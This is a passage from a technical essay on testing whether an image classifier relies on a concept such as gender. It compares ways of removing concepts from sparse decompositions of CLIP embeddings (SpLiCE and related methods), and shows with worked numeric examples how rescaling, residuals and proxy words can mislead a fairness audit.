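Subtracting the concept from the original embedding changes the score by the same amount as zeroing it, because the residual contributes **u** · **r** both before and after. But the two rules start from different scores, so they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a photograph passes if it scores above 0.3, its rebuilt embedding scores 0.9, and the residual lowers the original embedding's score to 0.6. If the concept contributes 0.5, zeroing it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 and the photograph still passes, but subtracting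 it lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.1 and the photograph fails.

### Two overlapping concepts

In a two-dimensional example, the atoms are **c**<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) for "woman" and **c**<sub>2</sub> = (0.8, 0.6) for "bride", and their similarity is 0.8. The photograph's embedding is an equal mix of the two, **z** = 0.5**c**<sub>1</sub> + 0.5**c**<sub>2</sub> = (0.9, 0.3). The head **u** = (1, 0) gives it a score of 0.9. The example leaves out the Lasso penalty, so the code reconstructs **z** exactly. For the averaging rule, the average weight on "woman" is set to 0.2.

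| Removal of "woman" | Embedding | Score | Drop | Score after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.90 | – | 0.95 |
| solve again | (0.72, 0.54) | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| replace by average | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| zero the weight | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| project out | (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Zeroing removes the 0.5 that came from "woman" but leaves 0.5 of "bride", which contributes 0.4 in the "woman" direction because the two concepts overlap. Projection removes that 0.4 as well. Solving again without "woman" instead raises the weight on "bride" from 0.5 to **c**<sub>2</sub> · **z** = 0.9, so "bride" now accounts for most of what "woman" had contributed.

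The drop of 0.18 is the least useful of these numbers for assessing the woman's complaint. She claims that the software reacts to gender, and "bride" conveys gender too, so the small drop shows that one word for gender can replace another. If a tester decides beforehand that both words belong to the concept and zeroes both, the drop is 0.9, the same as from projection. The two rules agree here only because the head responds only to the direction of "woman". If the head also used the second coordinate, zeroing both words would remove that contribution, but projecting out "woman" would not.

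Overlap also complicates explanations that add up similarities. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, introduce EZPC, which learns a direction **a**<sub>j</sub> for each concept and keeps it close to the concept's text embedding. With **v** for the image embedding and **t** for a class description, EZPC scores the class as

> (**v** · **a**<sub>1</sub>)(**a**<sub>1</sub> · **t**) + (**v** · **a**<sub>2</sub>)(**a**<sub>2</sub> · **t**) + …

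If **a**<sub>j</sub> has length 1, each term is exactly how much CLIP's own score **v** · **t** would drop if the tester projected that direction out. But the terms don't have to add up to CLIP's score. In the example, with the two atoms as directions and **u** in place of **t**, the terms are 0.9 and 0.72, which add up to 1.62, while the head's score is 0.9.

Ozdemir and colleagues train the directions to keep EZPC's class probabilities close to CLIP's, which limits the mismatch. They describe the explanations as faithful by construction, since EZPC adds up the concept terms to make its prediction. This is true of EZPC, but a company that runs ordinary CLIP uses a different score.

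A large term can also come mostly from the class description. For a photograph that EZPC classified as "sea", the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, though neither was visible. SpLiCE's sparse code reduces this problem, because a word with zero weight contributes nothing however similar it is to the class.

### What each rule leaves in the embedding

Subtracting a concept from the original embedding keeps everything the code missed, including part of the concept itself. The Lasso deducts λ from the weights, so it understates how much of the concept is there. In the earlier table of four made-up atoms, "woman" had a similarity of 0.45 to the photograph and, at λ = 0.2, a weight of 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 times the atom leaves a similarity of 0.20, almost half the original. A tester can avoid this by refitting the weights of the selected words without the penalty before subtracting.

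SpLiCE's weights describe the centred embedding after it has been scaled to length 1. Someone who subtracts w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub> from the uncentred embedding should therefore first multiply w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub> by the length of **z**<sub>img</sub> − **μ**<sub>img</sub>. An average similarity of 0.3 between images implies that this length is about 0.84, so skipping the multiplication removes about a fifth too much.

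Solving again is especially misleading for near-synonyms. In the earlier example, the Lasso gave "glasses" a weight of 0.25 and "eyewear" a weight of 0. If the tester forbids "glasses" and solves again, "eyewear" gets 0.21. For a head that points along "glasses", the score then falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, whereas zeroing the "glasses" weight takes it to 0. Solving again makes more sense after the tester has forbidden every word for the concept, because it then measures how well the rest of the vocabulary, including proxies, can make up for the loss.

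Zeroing "glasses" doesn't change the score of the man who passed because he wasn't wearing any, but projection does. If his centred embedding has a similarity of −0.1 to "glasses" and the head's response to the atom is −0.5, projection lowers his score by 0.05, because it removes the advantage of having less "glasses" in his embedding than the average photograph has.

Replacing the weight with its average affects him too. If a fifth of the staff have a weight of 0.25 on "glasses" and the others have zero, the average is 0.05, and his score falls by 0.025. The effect depends on which photographs are averaged. A weight of zero already corresponds roughly to the average amount in COCO's photographs. Averaging over the badge photographs instead compares him with his colleagues, which is probably closer to what a dispute is about.

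### Rescaling breaks the formula

The formula applies to **Cw** itself, but SpLiCE rescales this sum, adds the image mean, and rescales the result. Deleting a concept changes the sum's length, so the rescaling changes the weight of every remaining concept.

In the last column of the two-atom table, zeroing and re-solving each lower the score from 0.95 to 0.80. Only "bride" remains in either case, so rescaling removes the difference between its coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9. With several concepts left, the two rules would usually give different results even after rescaling. The drop of 0.15 is much smaller than the 0.5 that the formula gives.

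Rescaling can even produce an effect for a concept that the head ignores. The four made-up atoms were at right angles, with weights of 0.25 for "woman", 0.15 for "smile" and 0.05 for "office" at λ = 0.2. After rescaling to length 1, "smile" has a weight of 0.51. If the tester zeroes "woman" and rescales again, it rises to 0.95. Suppose the badge software penalises only smiles, with a response of −1. Deleting "woman" then lowers the score from −0.51 to −0.95, and a tester who overlooked the rescaling would wrongly conclude that the software favours women.

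Only the rescaling before the mean is added can change a zero-shot decision. The mean contributes a fixed amount to the difference between the class scores, which acts as a threshold that the rescaled concepts have to exceed. The last rescaling multiplies all class scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. For a probe with a constant term, both rescalings can change the decision.

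A simple remedy is to keep the divisors from the full code, dividing by the length that **Cw** had before the deletion and doing the same at the last step. The score change is then −w<sub>j</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>) divided by both lengths, so deleting a concept that the head ignores has no effect. The altered embedding no longer has length 1, but a linear head can still score it. Running the test with both the original and the recomputed divisors shows how much of a result comes from rescaling.

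### Changing the head instead

A probe trained on sparse codes has a weight v<sub>j</sub> for each concept, and its score is the sum of the products v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub>. Setting either v<sub>j</sub> or w<sub>j</sub> to zero removes the same product, so the two edits have the same effect on this classifier's score. The result would also match zeroing w<sub>j</sub> with the original head if every v<sub>j</sub> equalled **u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>, but training does not constrain the weights to those values.

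Bhalla and colleagues trained their probes using logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Like the Lasso, this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. If "glasses" and "eyewear" carry similar information, the probe may keep only "glasses" and give "eyewear" a weight of zero. That zero is a result of how the probe was trained, so it isn't evidence about how the badge software's own head treats eyewear.

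Retraining the head after the removal can reveal that other features carry the same information, but it doesn't test the software in dispute. If accuracy falls when the tester removes "woman" and recovers after retraining, the old head used the information and the new one uses a substitute. That substitute may be a proxy such as long hair, so the recovered accuracy doesn't show that the new software is fair.

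### The glasses experiment

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to make a face recognition system indifferent to glasses. They worked with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and used gender classification in place of face recognition. Besides deleting "glasses" and "eyewear" from the codes for the zero-shot classifiers, they trained probes for both tasks on the sparse codes and removed the probes' weights on the concept. The accuracies were:

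| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot head on rebuilt embeddings | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| probe on sparse codes | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

On the original embeddings, the zero-shot heads reached 0.91 for glasses and 0.98 for gender. The effect of the removal is the difference from the score on the rebuilt embeddings, not the original ones, so it is 19 points for glasses rather than 22.

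The fall in glasses accuracy is a check that the removal worked, and the change in gender accuracy is the measure of how much the gender classifier relies on glasses. If glasses accuracy had stayed at 0.88, an unchanged gender accuracy would not have been evidence against reliance, because the gender classifier could still have been using the glasses.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the intervention had minimal effect on gender classification. The zero-shot result fits that conclusion and is unsurprising, because the zero-shot gender head is the difference between two text embeddings, so "glasses" matters to it only if the word is closer to one gender's description than to the other's. The probe result is less clear, because the probe lost 4 points after starting only 39 points above chance. If one gender wears glasses more often in these photographs, a probe trained on them could have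 learned to use glasses as a cue. Whether 4 points is a lot also depends on how much the probe would have lost if an unrelated concept had been removed.

These averages also dilute the effect, because zeroing can change the answer only for photographs whose codes contain "glasses" or "eyewear". Since zero-shot glasses accuracy fell by 19 points, at least 19% of the photographs had such codes. If the gender test used the same photographs, its overall fall of 1 point could be a fall of up to about 5 points among those affected. The same calculation for the probes gives up to 14 points. If half of the photographs were affected, the falls would be 2 and 8 points. A test of reliance on glasses should report results separately for people who wear them.

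Accuracy is hard to interpret without the class balance. Bhalla and colleagues give 0.50 as the random level, but a coin flip is right half the time whatever the balance, and they don't report how many people in the test wore glasses. If 31% did, a classifier that always answered "no glasses" would score 0.69, the same as the classifier after removal, so the removal could have been complete. If half did, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.69 would still recognise at least 38% of the wearers. The share of wearers recognised and the share of other people wrongly classified as wearers would have shown whether the classifier could still detect glasses.

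The balance also matters for the gender figure. If 5% of the photographs show women with glasses, a 1-point fall in overall accuracy could mean that the classifier newly mistakes a fifth of these women for men and makes no new mistakes about anyone else.

### Checking that the removal worked

The easiest but weakest check is to decompose the altered embedding again and see whether the concept reappears. In the two-atom example, zeroing "woman" leaves 0.5 times "bride". Decomposing this again gives 0.5 for "bride" and zero for "woman", so the check passes even though the embedding still has a similarity of 0.8 to "woman".

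A zero-shot classifier for the concept would detect that overlap. For the badge photographs, the tester could use the gender score of Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, which compares an embedding with descriptions of a man's and a woman's face. If this score still identifies gender 95% of the time after the tester deletes "woman", an unchanged badge score shows only that deleting the word wasn't enough to remove gender. The tester should then delete more words or switch to projection, and repeat the gender check before looking at the badge score again.

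Training a new probe for the concept on the altered embeddings is an even stricter test, because the probe can find traces of the concept that don't resemble the word. A new probe can often still detect the concept after one direction has been projected out, but some erasure methods guarantee that no linear probe can.

Editing a probe's weights does not change the embedding, so the glasses probe's fall from 0.88 to 0.59 shows only that this probe got most of its information about glasses from the words that Bhalla and colleagues chose. Other words in the code may still carry information about glasses that the gender probe can use.

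A successful check isn't enough either, because a removal can destroy more than the intended concept. Deleting the whole embedding, for example, would also ruin glasses recognition. Li and colleagues represent each concept by a group of atoms and can delete the group's contribution all at once. They illustrate these deletions with images retrieved or generated from the altered embeddings. These images can show an obvious side effect, such as a changed background, but they don't measure how much that side effect changes a classifier's score.

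### Choosing an outcome measure

The change in score is the most sensitive measure because it can show that a head uses a concept even when no decision changes. It also doesn't require labels. But a change of 0.1 is large if most photographs score within 0.05 of the threshold and trivial if their scores are spread between −5 and 5. The tester should report the change with the spread of scores and their distance to the threshold. Increases and decreases can cancel out, so if the average change is near zero, the tester should also report the average absolute change.

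The share of decisions that flip is closer to what a rejected applicant cares about. It depends heavily on how many photographs lie near the threshold, so the same head can show many flips at one company and none at another. The tester should count flips from "fail" to "pass" separately from flips the other way, and also needs to say whether the share is of all photographs or only of those that contained the concept.

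The change in accuracy doesn't determine how many predictions flipped. When accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.96 in a two-class task, errors rise from 3 to 4 in every 100 predictions. This could result from as few as 1 flip, or from as many as 7 if the removal corrected all three old errors and introduced four new ones. For the gender probe, the fall from 0.89 to 0.85 is consistent with 4 to 26 flips per 100.

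Measuring accuracy by group requires correct labels, which may not exist for the badge software. If the labels are past decisions by the company's staff, and the staff rejected women's photographs more readily than men's, removing a concept can make the software fairer but lower its measured accuracy.

A gap between groups is attractive in a discrimination case because it is a single number about inequality. But it can mislead when reported alone. Zhao and colleagues classified CelebA photographs by hair colour, blonde or not, and treated glasses as the irrelevant cue. They report average accuracy, the accuracy of the worst-performing group, and the gap between these two figures, all in per cent:

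| Embedding | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 81.2 | 74.2 | 7.0 |
| rebuilt from all concepts | 78.1 | 74.9 | 3.2 |
| rebuilt without the glasses concepts | 82.6 | 75.1 | 7.5 |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is smallest for the rebuilt embeddings that still contain the glasses concepts, because rebuilding lowered the average by 3.1 points. Removing the concepts more than doubled the gap, so a tester who looked only at the gap would conclude that the removal had done harm. But the removal raised the worst group's accuracy by 0.2 points, which is little evidence that the glasses concepts had been lowering that group's accuracy.

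For the badge software, the relevant gap is between the scores or pass rates of women and men. With a linear head and no rescaling, zeroing a concept changes the difference between the women's average score and the men's by

> −(average weight among women − average weight among men) × (**u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>)

If "woman" has an average weight of 0.25 in women's codes and 0.01 in men's, and the head's response to it is −0.4, zeroing it raises women's average score by 0.096 relative to men's. Replacing the weight with its average over the whole staff changes the difference by the same amount, because everyone gets the same value and it cancels out. The formula also applies to proxies. If "long hair" has average weights of 0.20 and 0.02 and the head's response is −0.5, it contributes 0.09 to the difference, almost as much as "woman" does. How many more women would pass depends on how many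 are close enough to the threshold for the change to move them above it.

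## Checking that the reconstruction stands in for the original embedding

The deployed badge software classifies original embeddings, but the ablation is run on reconstructions. The results apply to the software only if its head responds to both in the same way.

*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that testing whether an explanation is faithful requires turning it into a surrogate that produces outputs and measuring how far those outputs are from the model's. With SpLiCE, the surrogate is easy to build because it is the original head applied to the reconstructions.

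### SpLiCE's similarity and accuracy figures

Bhalla and colleagues compared reconstructions with original embeddings by cosine similarity and by zero-shot accuracy. The similarity was low, and often no better than with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. A random dictionary is harder to beat than it may seem, because with that many directions in 512 dimensions, some lie near any target by chance, and adding up the twenty nearest gives a similarity of about 0.55.

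Adding the image mean back also raises the similarity. The mean's average similarity to the embeddings is about 0.55, equal to its length, although it contains nothing about any particular photograph. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* accepts SpLiCE reconstructions of location embeddings partly because their similarity to the originals is "substantially above 0". That may be enough for describing what embeddings contain, but for uncentred image embeddings the mean alone would pass the same test.

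The accuracies look much better:

| Dataset | Concepts per image | Original embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |

On VOC 2007, at least 9 in every 100 predictions changed from right to wrong. The rise in accuracy on CIFAR100 is also a discrepancy, because an exact reconstruction would have produced the same predictions. At least 1.8% of them must have changed. Higher accuracy is welcome in a classifier, but it doesn't help a tester find out why the original classifier made a decision.

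Later runs of SpLiCE did worse. Ozdemir and colleagues ran the official code with default settings on a version of CLIP with a different image encoder, and combined the accuracies on two sets of classes into a harmonic mean. This mean fell from 0.408 to 0.270 on CIFAR100, from 0.530 to 0.300 on ImageNet, and from 0.474 to 0.070 on CUB, a dataset of bird species. SpLiCE was a rival to their own method and they didn't tune it, so tuning might give better results. But Bhalla and colleagues had reported that an encoder of the same type gave results similar to their main ones. The accuracy retained evidently depends on the settings and the task, so a tester has to measure it on the classifier in dispute.

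### Similar accuracy, different predictions

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured how well reconstructions preserve CLIP's own predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. They took the measure from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025), which introduced a method called EXPLAIN-R. EXPLAIN-R builds its embeddings from concepts that a separate captioning model detects in the image. Their own method, GRACE, learns a decomposition that preserves the similarities between images instead of matching each embedding separately. On ImageNet they report, in per cent:

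| Embedding | Accuracy | Agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 61.9 | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| GRACE | 48.0 | 60.2 |

SpLiCE's accuracy is 19 points below CLIP's, but about 49% of its predictions differ from CLIP's. The other 30 points don't affect overall accuracy because they consist of gains and losses that cancel out and of wrong answers that became different wrong answers. EXPLAIN-R is 8 points more accurate than SpLiCE, but its predictions match CLIP's slightly less often.

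The clearest example of similar accuracy with low agreement is the task of finding the COCO image that belongs to a caption. EXPLAIN-R ranked the right image first for 47.4% of captions and CLIP for 47.5%, but their agreement was only 39.7%. The pattern is milder for SpLiCE on EgoMCQ, where a model picks which of five video clips matches a description. Accuracy fell by 6 points when the clips came from different videos and by 3 points when they came from the same one, while agreement was 70.4%.

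ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so a small change in an embedding can easily change the top class. A classifier with only two classes, such as the badge software, should agree with its surrogate more often, though part of that agreement will be due to chance.

### A small residual with most of the score

High similarity wouldn't settle the matter either. Take the earlier two-atom example and add a third coordinate that neither atom covers:

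> embedding **z** = (0.9, 0.3, 0.2)
>
> atoms (1, 0, 0) for "woman" and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "bride"
>
> head **u** = (0.1, 0, 1)

Without a penalty, the best code gives each atom a weight of 0.5, and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0.3, 0). Its similarity to **z** is 0.98, much higher than SpLiCE reaches with short codes. The residual, (0, 0, 0.2), accounts for about 4% of the embedding's squared length.

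The head's score depends mostly on the third coordinate. It gives the original embedding a score of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29 and the reconstruction a score of 0.09, so the residual accounts for more than two thirds of the original score. Zeroing "woman" lowers the reconstruction's score from 0.09 to 0.04, a cut of 56%, but the same drop of 0.05 is only 17% of the original score. If photographs pass above 0.06, the reconstruction goes from a pass to a fail in the test, while the deployed classifier's score would fall from 0.29 to 0.24, which still passes.

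Replacing the original embedding with its reconstruction shifts a linear head's score by **u** · **r**, where **u** is the head's weight vector and **r** is the residual. The shift can be as large as the length of **u** times the length of **r**. It is nearly that large in this example, because **u** points almost exactly in a direction the dictionary can't represent. Cosine similarity measures only the size of the residual, but the shift also depends on the residual's direction.

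Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a related result for linear probes. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and equally sparse codes even though each better preserves what a probe can read about a different property. Deshpande also trained sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalised changes in what probes could read. This reduced those changes by about 11% without increasing reconstruction error.

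Ranking two methods by how much variance they explain can give the opposite order from ranking them by how well they preserve a model's predictions. In *ReSAE* (2026), one type of sparse autoencoder explained less of the variance in a language model's activations than the standard type, but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations in several layers at once.

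Allowing more concepts makes the residual smaller, but slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for sparse autoencoders on COCO images embedded with SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Increasing the number of active atoms from 32 to 128 reduced the residual from 0.34 to 0.24. A list of 128 concepts is also much harder to read than a list of ten.

### Is the residual noise?

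Bhalla and colleagues explain the low similarity by saying that CLIP encodes non-semantic "noise" as well as the meaning of an image, while SpLiCE encodes only the meaning. On this view, the residual is mostly noise and dropping it does little harm. Their test with a random dictionary supports part of this explanation. Word atoms often came no closer to the embeddings than random atoms did, but they preserved far more accuracy. This shows that word atoms capture something that matters for recognising objects, but not that the residual is meaningless.

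There is evidence that the residual contains more than noise. Adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy, so the shorter vocabulary had left useful information about the classes in the residual. Peirone and colleagues also had CLIP match photographs from the Flickr30k dataset with their captions. It ranked a correct caption first for 67.2% of the photographs with the original embeddings and for 36.4% with SpLiCE's reconstructions. Captions describe what is in a picture, so this drop suggests that the reconstructions lost information about the pictures' content.

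We would expect the better score on CIFAR100 if the residual contained some noise. But what counts as noise depends on the head. Software that judges badge photographs should react to lighting and camera orientation, which Bhalla and colleagues count as non-semantic. So even if they are right about the residual, it could contain most of what the software bases its decisions on.

A contested attribute can end up in the residual even when the vocabulary has a word for it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, for orthogonal atoms, sparse codes recover a cue that lies along one atom but suppress content spread evenly over many. Suppose an attribute contributes a vector of length 0.5 to the embedding. If it lies along one atom, the Lasso at λ = 0.2 gives that atom a weight of 0.3. If it is spread equally over 25 atoms, its similarity to each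 is only 0.1, so the Lasso sets all 25 weights to zero and leaves the whole attribute in the residual. A linear head that weights those 25 directions equally still receives all of it from the original embedding.

Gender presentation shows in hair, make-up, clothing and face shape, so part of it could plausibly be spread out like this. A tester can measure whether it is, and whether the badge software's head responds to it. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort.

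### Comparing individual decisions

Before deleting any concepts, the tester runs the original head on each photograph's original embedding and on its full reconstruction, and counts how often the two decisions match. In the woman's case, the tester checks her own photograph first. If the head accepts its reconstruction, removing concepts from that reconstruction can't show why the head rejected the original.

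Overall agreement is easy to overrate when most photographs pass. Two classifiers that each independently pass a random 90% of photographs will agree on about 82% of them. Suppose the software rejects 100 of 1,000 photographs and the head rejects 100 of the reconstructions, but only 75 photographs are rejected by both. Agreement is 95%, but the head passes the reconstructions of 25 of the 100 photographs that the software rejected. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for the photographs that the software rejected.

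Rebuilding the embeddings should also change the results much less than the ablation does. In the glasses experiment, rebuilding lowered the zero-shot gender classifier's accuracy by 1 point, as much as removing the glasses concepts did. For glasses recognition, rebuilding lowered accuracy by only 3 points, while removal lowered it by 19.

Training a new head on the reconstructions can't replace this check, because the new head can adapt to them. Deshpande points out that rotating all the embeddings leaves the predictions of refitted probes unchanged, even though a head with fixed weights receives different inputs.

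### Groups and borderline photographs

High agreement within each group isn't enough, because the disagreements can move the groups' pass rates in opposite directions. In the example with 1,000 photographs, 25 went from fail to pass and 25 from pass to fail. Suppose there are 500 women and 500 men, the new passes are all women, and the new failures are all men. Agreement is 95% in both groups, but the women's pass rate has risen by 5 points and the men's has fallen by 5. The gap between them has shifted by 10 points before the tester has removed any concepts, so an ablation run on these reconstructions would start from a different gap from the one the women complained about.

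Rebuilding embeddings can change the gaps between groups. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues on celebrity photographs, it more than halved the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. With the same method, the gap only fell from 46.7 to 46.5 points on a dataset of birds, while overall accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras fell from 6.2% to 3.8%. A reconstruction that passes the check on a public dataset may therefore fail it on the company's photographs.

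The tester should also check agreement separately for photographs that score close to the threshold. Rebuilding can change a decision only if **u** · **r** is at least as large as the photograph's distance from the threshold, so decisions on photographs far from it will usually agree and raise the average. But an ablation is most likely to flip decisions on the borderline photographs. If agreement is 98% overall but 70% near the threshold, a count of flipped decisions will depend mostly on the least reliable reconstructions.

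### Probing the residual for the contested concept

To check whether the residual contains gender information, the tester can compute residuals for many photographs, train a linear probe to predict gender from some of them, and test the probe on residuals from photographs of other people. Accuracy near chance means that this probe cannot predict gender from the residual. For comparison, the tester should train the same kind of probe on the original embeddings.

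If the probe does predict gender from the residual, the result is harder to interpret, because the Lasso's penalty shrinks the weights in the code and so leaves some of each atom in the residual. At the Lasso's solution, the residual's dot product with every atom in the code is exactly λ. In the example with four made-up atoms, at λ = 0.2, the dot product is 0.20 for "woman", "smile" and "office", but only 0.10 for "lamp", which isn't in the code. A probe could learn to recognise women from this leftover alone, so the tester should train it again on residuals from codes refitted without the penalty. If it still predicts gender well, the codes have missed gender information that shrinkage doesn't explain.

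With a linear head, one more calculation shows how much the residual contributes to the score gap between women and men. If **r** is the difference between the original embedding and the final reconstruction, after all rescaling, then

> score gap on originals = score gap on reconstructions + gap in **u** · **r**

where each gap is the women's average minus the men's. Suppose women score 0.20 lower than men on the original embeddings and 0.05 lower on the reconstructions. Then three quarters of the gap comes from the residual, and no deletion of words from the code can account for it. The residual's share may come from gender or from something correlated with it, such as the lighting in one office. To separate these, the tester can project the gender probe's direction out of the residual and see how much of the gap remains.

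### Repeating the ablation with the residual kept

The last check subtracts the concept from the original embedding instead of the reconstruction. Without rescaling, this can change decisions and percentages like the 56% and 17% above, but a linear head's score changes by the same amount either way.

SpLiCE rescales its reconstruction, which can greatly exaggerate a concept. In the example with four atoms, the weighted sum has a length of only 0.30 at λ = 0.2, and its similarity to the photograph's centred embedding is 0.60. Rescaling the sum to length 1 makes up for the missing residual by enlarging every weight in the code, so the weight on "woman" rises from 0.25 to 0.85. The original embedding's similarity to "woman" was 0.45, so the reconstruction contains almost twice as much of the concept. For a head that points along "woman", deleting the word lowers the reconstruction's score by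 0.85 (with the divisors held fixed, and before the image mean is added). Subtracting the weight of 0.25 from the original embedding lowers its score by 0.25, and projecting out the whole direction would lower it by only 0.45.

An experiment by Peirone and colleagues shows how much the choice of decomposition can matter. They took pairs of similar videos, zeroed one concept, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured the videos' similarity again. The similarity dropped sharply with SpLiCE, although the videos still had the same kind of location, subject and objects, but hardly changed with GRACE. They attribute the drop to SpLiCE's tendency to put most of the weight on a few concepts. These are illustrations rather than averages over a dataset, but both cases used the same video encoder, so the difference came from the decompositions.

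If the ablation gives different results with and without the residual, the version with the residual is the better guide to the deployed classifier, because it starts from the score the software actually gave. But this version also keeps any part of the concept that the sparse code missed, so the tester has to repeat the gender check on these altered embeddings before treating an unchanged decision as evidence that the software ignores gender.

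## When removing a concept changes nothing

Suppose the reconstruction of the rejected photograph passes the checks, the tester deletes "woman", and the software still rejects the photograph. This shows only that deleting this one word didn't lift the score above the threshold, so the company can't conclude from it that its software ignores gender.

The strength of an unchanged decision as evidence that a classifier ignores gender depends on how often classifiers that rely on gender would also keep their decision. Suppose that 95% of classifiers that ignore gender keep their decision after the gender concept is removed, and so do 60% of those that rely on it. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, an unchanged decision raises the probability that the classifier ignores gender from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. To make the evidence stronger, the tester has to lower the 60% by checking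 for ways the classifier could still rely on gender after the removal.

| Why the decision may stand despite reliance | Check |
|---|---|
| The score rose but stayed below the threshold | Report the change in score as well as the decision |
| The code gives "woman" no weight in this photograph | Test photographs in which the word has weight, or project its direction out |
| The vocabulary has no word for the attribute | Add the word and decompose again |
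| The information is in the residual | Probe the residual for gender |
| Words such as "lady" or "lipstick" carry the same signal | Remove growing groups of words and train a fresh gender probe each time |
| The head uses a proxy such as long hair | Remove the proxy's words as a separate group, and compare matched photographs |

Related words and proxies take the most work, because the tester doesn't know in advance how many there are. Some are specific to a dataset. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that "woman" and "swimwear" go together in CIFAR100, because many of the women in the dataset wear swimwear. Deleting "woman" from a classifier's input would leave "swimwear" in place.

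### Removing growing groups of words

Made-up numbers show how related words can hide reliance. The badge software passes photographs that score above 0, and the woman's reconstruction scores −0.06. "Woman" contributes −0.03 to this score, "lady" −0.02, "lipstick" −0.02 and "long hair" −0.04, while all other words together contribute +0.05. If the tester deletes any one of the four words, the photograph still fails. The result changes when the tester deletes them cumulatively:

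| Words removed | Score | Decision | Accuracy of a fresh gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.06 | fail | 96% |
| woman | −0.03 | fail | 95% |
| woman, lady | −0.01 | fail | 93% |
| woman, lady, lipstick | +0.01 | pass | 84% |
| woman, lady, lipstick, long hair | +0.05 | pass | 71% |

For the last column, the tester deletes the same words from all of the company's photographs, trains a new probe on some of the altered embeddings, and tests it on the rest. Deleting "woman" alone lowers the probe's accuracy by only one point.

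The tester should fix the order in which words are deleted before looking at any badge scores. Someone who keeps deleting words until the photograph passes will usually succeed, because deleting any word with a negative contribution raises the score. The words can be ordered by similarity to "woman", but this can miss words like "lipstick", which name something else that appears in the same photographs. A second list should therefore rank words by how well their weights predict gender in the company's own photographs. It also helps to report words that mean gender separately from words for things that go with it, since the law may treat proxies differently.

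Removing every explicit word for an attribute from a text can leave most of the information about that attribute in place. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict a person's gender from a short professional biography, with 99% accuracy. When they removed the explicit gender indicators, such as "he" and "she", from all the biographies and trained the model again, its accuracy was still 90%.

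Chance accuracy is often the wrong target for the fresh probe. If the women's photographs in the company's collection are blurrier than the men's, a probe can predict gender from blur even after the tester has removed every trace of gender itself. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested a method that trains a classifier and a probe against each other, and found that the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level set by the correlation between the concept and the task. They point out that a probe would reach this level even if the removal had worked perfectly, but that reaching it doesn't prove the removal worked. Jourdan and colleagues use a similar floor for their biographies, the accuracy of guessing gender from occupation alone.

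One way around the problem is to train the probe only on photographs that are alike in the correlated respect, such as those that the staff accepted or those of similar sharpness. Kumar and colleagues do the equivalent by keeping only examples with the same task label. A probe that still succeeds on such a subset is using something other than the task label.

### An aircraft classifier that no single feature decided

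*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows that a single feature can matter very little even when the part of the image it responds to matters a lot. Sharma trained a network to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Near its end, the network represents each photograph as 768 numbers at each of 49 positions. Sharma decomposed these representations using a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and picked eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and fuselage windows. Sharma then tested each feature on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

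| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| suppress a random feature at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| blur the 3×3 block of patches around the strongest activation | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| blur a random 3×3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The contrast is sharpest for a feature that mostly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wings. Blurring the block around its strongest activation changed 54% of the predictions, while suppressing the feature everywhere lowered the score by 0.012.

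Sharma concludes that the network spreads its evidence over several features and positions. This is the most likely explanation, but the blurring results overstate how much of that evidence comes from the named part. A 3×3 block covers up to 9 of the 49 positions, so blurring it also destroys whatever else is there, such as the engine next to the landing gear. The features also don't match single parts cleanly. One of the landing gear features sometimes responds to engines.

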